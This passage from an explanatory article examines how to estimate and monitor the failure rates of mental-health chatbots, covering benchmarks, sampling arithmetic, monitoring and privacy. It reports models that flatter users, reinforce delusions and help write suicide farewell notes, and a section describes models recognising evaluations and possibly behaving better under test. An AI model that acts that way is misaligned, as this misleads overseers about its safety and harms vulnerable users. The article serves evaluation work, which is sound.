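| Measurement | Result | Sample | Real traffic or chosen tests |
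|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's count, cited by Bentley and colleagues | About 1.2 million users a week indicate a suicide plan or intent | ChatGPT's weekly users | Real traffic |
| Anthropic's study of personal guidance | Sycophancy in 9% of conversations | About 38,000 conversations | Real traffic |
| Transluce | The newest models reinforce delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations | Over 50,000 conversations, all models together | Chosen tests |
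| SIM-VAIL | Scores on 13 kinds of risk | 810 conversations, nine chatbots | Chosen tests |
| MentalHealthBench | Points for clinical criteria | 1,215 synthetic conversations, four answers per model | Chosen tests |

Transluce found large improvements in newer models. The older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 had reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but many still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and a few helped with farewell notes.

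The rates for ordinary users are probably lower than these percentages, because Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases. The sample is also small for measuring very rare failures. If the 50,000 conversations were split evenly, each model variant had about 650. A variant that never encouraged suicide in 650 conversations could still do so in up to 0.5% of conversations like these.

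The results also depend on how realistic the simulated users are. *SimAI* (2026) warns that the safety findings from its simulator of psychiatric patients are "conditional on its validity". Transluce checked its simulated users with human labels, automated diagnostics and information about real use from OpenAI and Anthropic.

MentalHealthBench has a similar limitation. Emergencies make up 28.3% of its conversations, and Diario TI reports that the mix of topics does not match real use of ChatGPT. Suppose a model fails in 1% of emergencies and 0.1% of other conversations. Its overall failure rate would be about 0.35% on a benchmark with that mix, but about 0.1% on a service where one conversation in 1,000 is an emergency. To forecast failures in real use, an evaluator has to multiply the failure rate for each kind of conversation by its share of the traffic and add the results.

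The estimate needs enough conversations of each kind. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI benchmark. Of these, 89 (26.8%) concerned postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) suicidal crisis and three (0.9%) psychosis. A model could therefore handle psychosis badly every time with little effect on its average score. The paper recommends reporting results and kinds of failure for each subgroup.

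### What the estimate leaves out

The company's test used opening messages, but the worst advice may come much later in a conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested models on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Longer histories substantially increased the rate of harmful responses, and larger or newer models were not consistently better. SIM-VAIL stopped after ten turns, so it couldn't have found failures that appear only in longer conversations.

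The system prompt and other parts of a product can change the answers too. Most outside evaluators test models through an API, a connection for software developers, whereas most people use an app. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. The apps were not generally safer than the API, apart from showing banners that point users to help. This is useful evidence about those apps, but a dementia charity that writes its own system prompt still has to test that prompt.

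An estimate may also go out of date quickly as new models are released. Anthropic published its *System Card* (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, the card for Claude Opus 5 about eight weeks later, on July 24, and the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 under six weeks after that, on September 1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a test result for one may not hold for the other. But the extra safeguards cover fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so they may make no difference to a carer.

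After each update, the company could give the new model the eight messages that led to failures before. This takes little work, but it can only show whether the model still fails on those messages. Finding new failures requires a new random sample, which could also include kinds of questions that users have only recently begun to ask.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in the test than with real users. Anthropic examined both user wellbeing and test recognition before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model "is often able to distinguish evaluations from real-world deployment", even when it doesn't mention this in its output. The model mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 did, but that is weak reassurance if it can recognise tests without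 mentioning them.

According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did. Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri results were wrong.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes the answers. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that test recognition wasn't distorting the results for Opus 4.6 much, though he expected later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less. Suppose the carers' chatbot recognised 90% of test messages and never failed on those. The measured rate would then be a tenth of the true one, and the central forecast of 40 failures a month should have been 400. The interval would not account for this error. Testing could also overstate the failure rate, if a model treats a simulated crisis as fiction and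 plays along.

Using real messages probably makes it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested. A carer's own words, sent with the product's usual system prompt, give it few clues. Repeating the message thousands of times adds no more, because each answer comes from a new conversation. A simulated user who has to keep up a story for twenty messages is more likely to sound artificial.

### Checking the forecast after release

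After launch, the company can check its forecast by judging a random sample of real answers. If it samples 5% of them, or 100,000 a month, it should find about two failures a month at the central rate. Finding eight or more would be a strong warning, because even at the high rate that would happen in only about one month in 20. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, since there is a 13.5% chance of that at the central rate. By the rule of three, finding none would still be compatible with up to 60 failures a month among all users.

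Monitoring also finds problems only after people have received bad answers. With a 5% sample, 20 failures occur on average for each one the company sees. Judging every answer would find problems sooner but would cost 20 times as much.

Judging every answer would also mean that people read more private messages. If the judge wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000, reviewers of the 5% sample would read about 100 conversations a month, nearly all of them false alarms. If the company judged every answer, they would read about 2,000. These messages may describe a parent's illness, family violence or a user's wish to die. But unless someone reads them, the company can't tell real failures from false alarms.

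OpenAI and Anthropic found a partial solution in their work with Transluce. Axios reports that they scanned users' chats and shared anonymized patterns instead of the conversations. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. Such patterns can show that a test population doesn't match real users, but outsiders can't use them to check whether a particular answer was harmful.

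Complaints and lawsuits are another source of information. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Rodrigo, 2026) mentions parents who sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son to take his own life. A single case like this can justify changing a product, but it can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many similar cases never became public.

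### Whether a number creates false confidence

Publishing a failure probability could make people too confident. "Two in 100,000" sounds like a fixed property of the model, but it depends on the settings, the judge and the population, which people may leave out when they repeat the figure. Jones and colleagues warn that underestimates in particular can give developers a false sense of security.

A passing result can be even more misleading. October Health's *Mental health concern recognition* reports that the company's mental health chatbot passed all 100 synthetic test cases. To pass, an answer had to reach a minimum score and clear a separate check for harm. The company discloses that the test didn't include the complete chat system or its memory across several messages.

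Even if the cases had been a random sample of real messages, a score of 100 out of 100 would still allow for a failure rate as high as 3%. For a service that gives two million answers a month, that would be up to 60,000 failures a month. Readers can see this possibility from the interval but not from the pass mark.

An interval can still mislead if readers think it covers every source of error, so the company in the example should state its main assumptions next to the range and show how the range changes if they are wrong. It could report 17 to 79 failures a month if the model can't recognise the test, and about 170 to 790 if it recognises 90% of the test messages and behaves perfectly on those.
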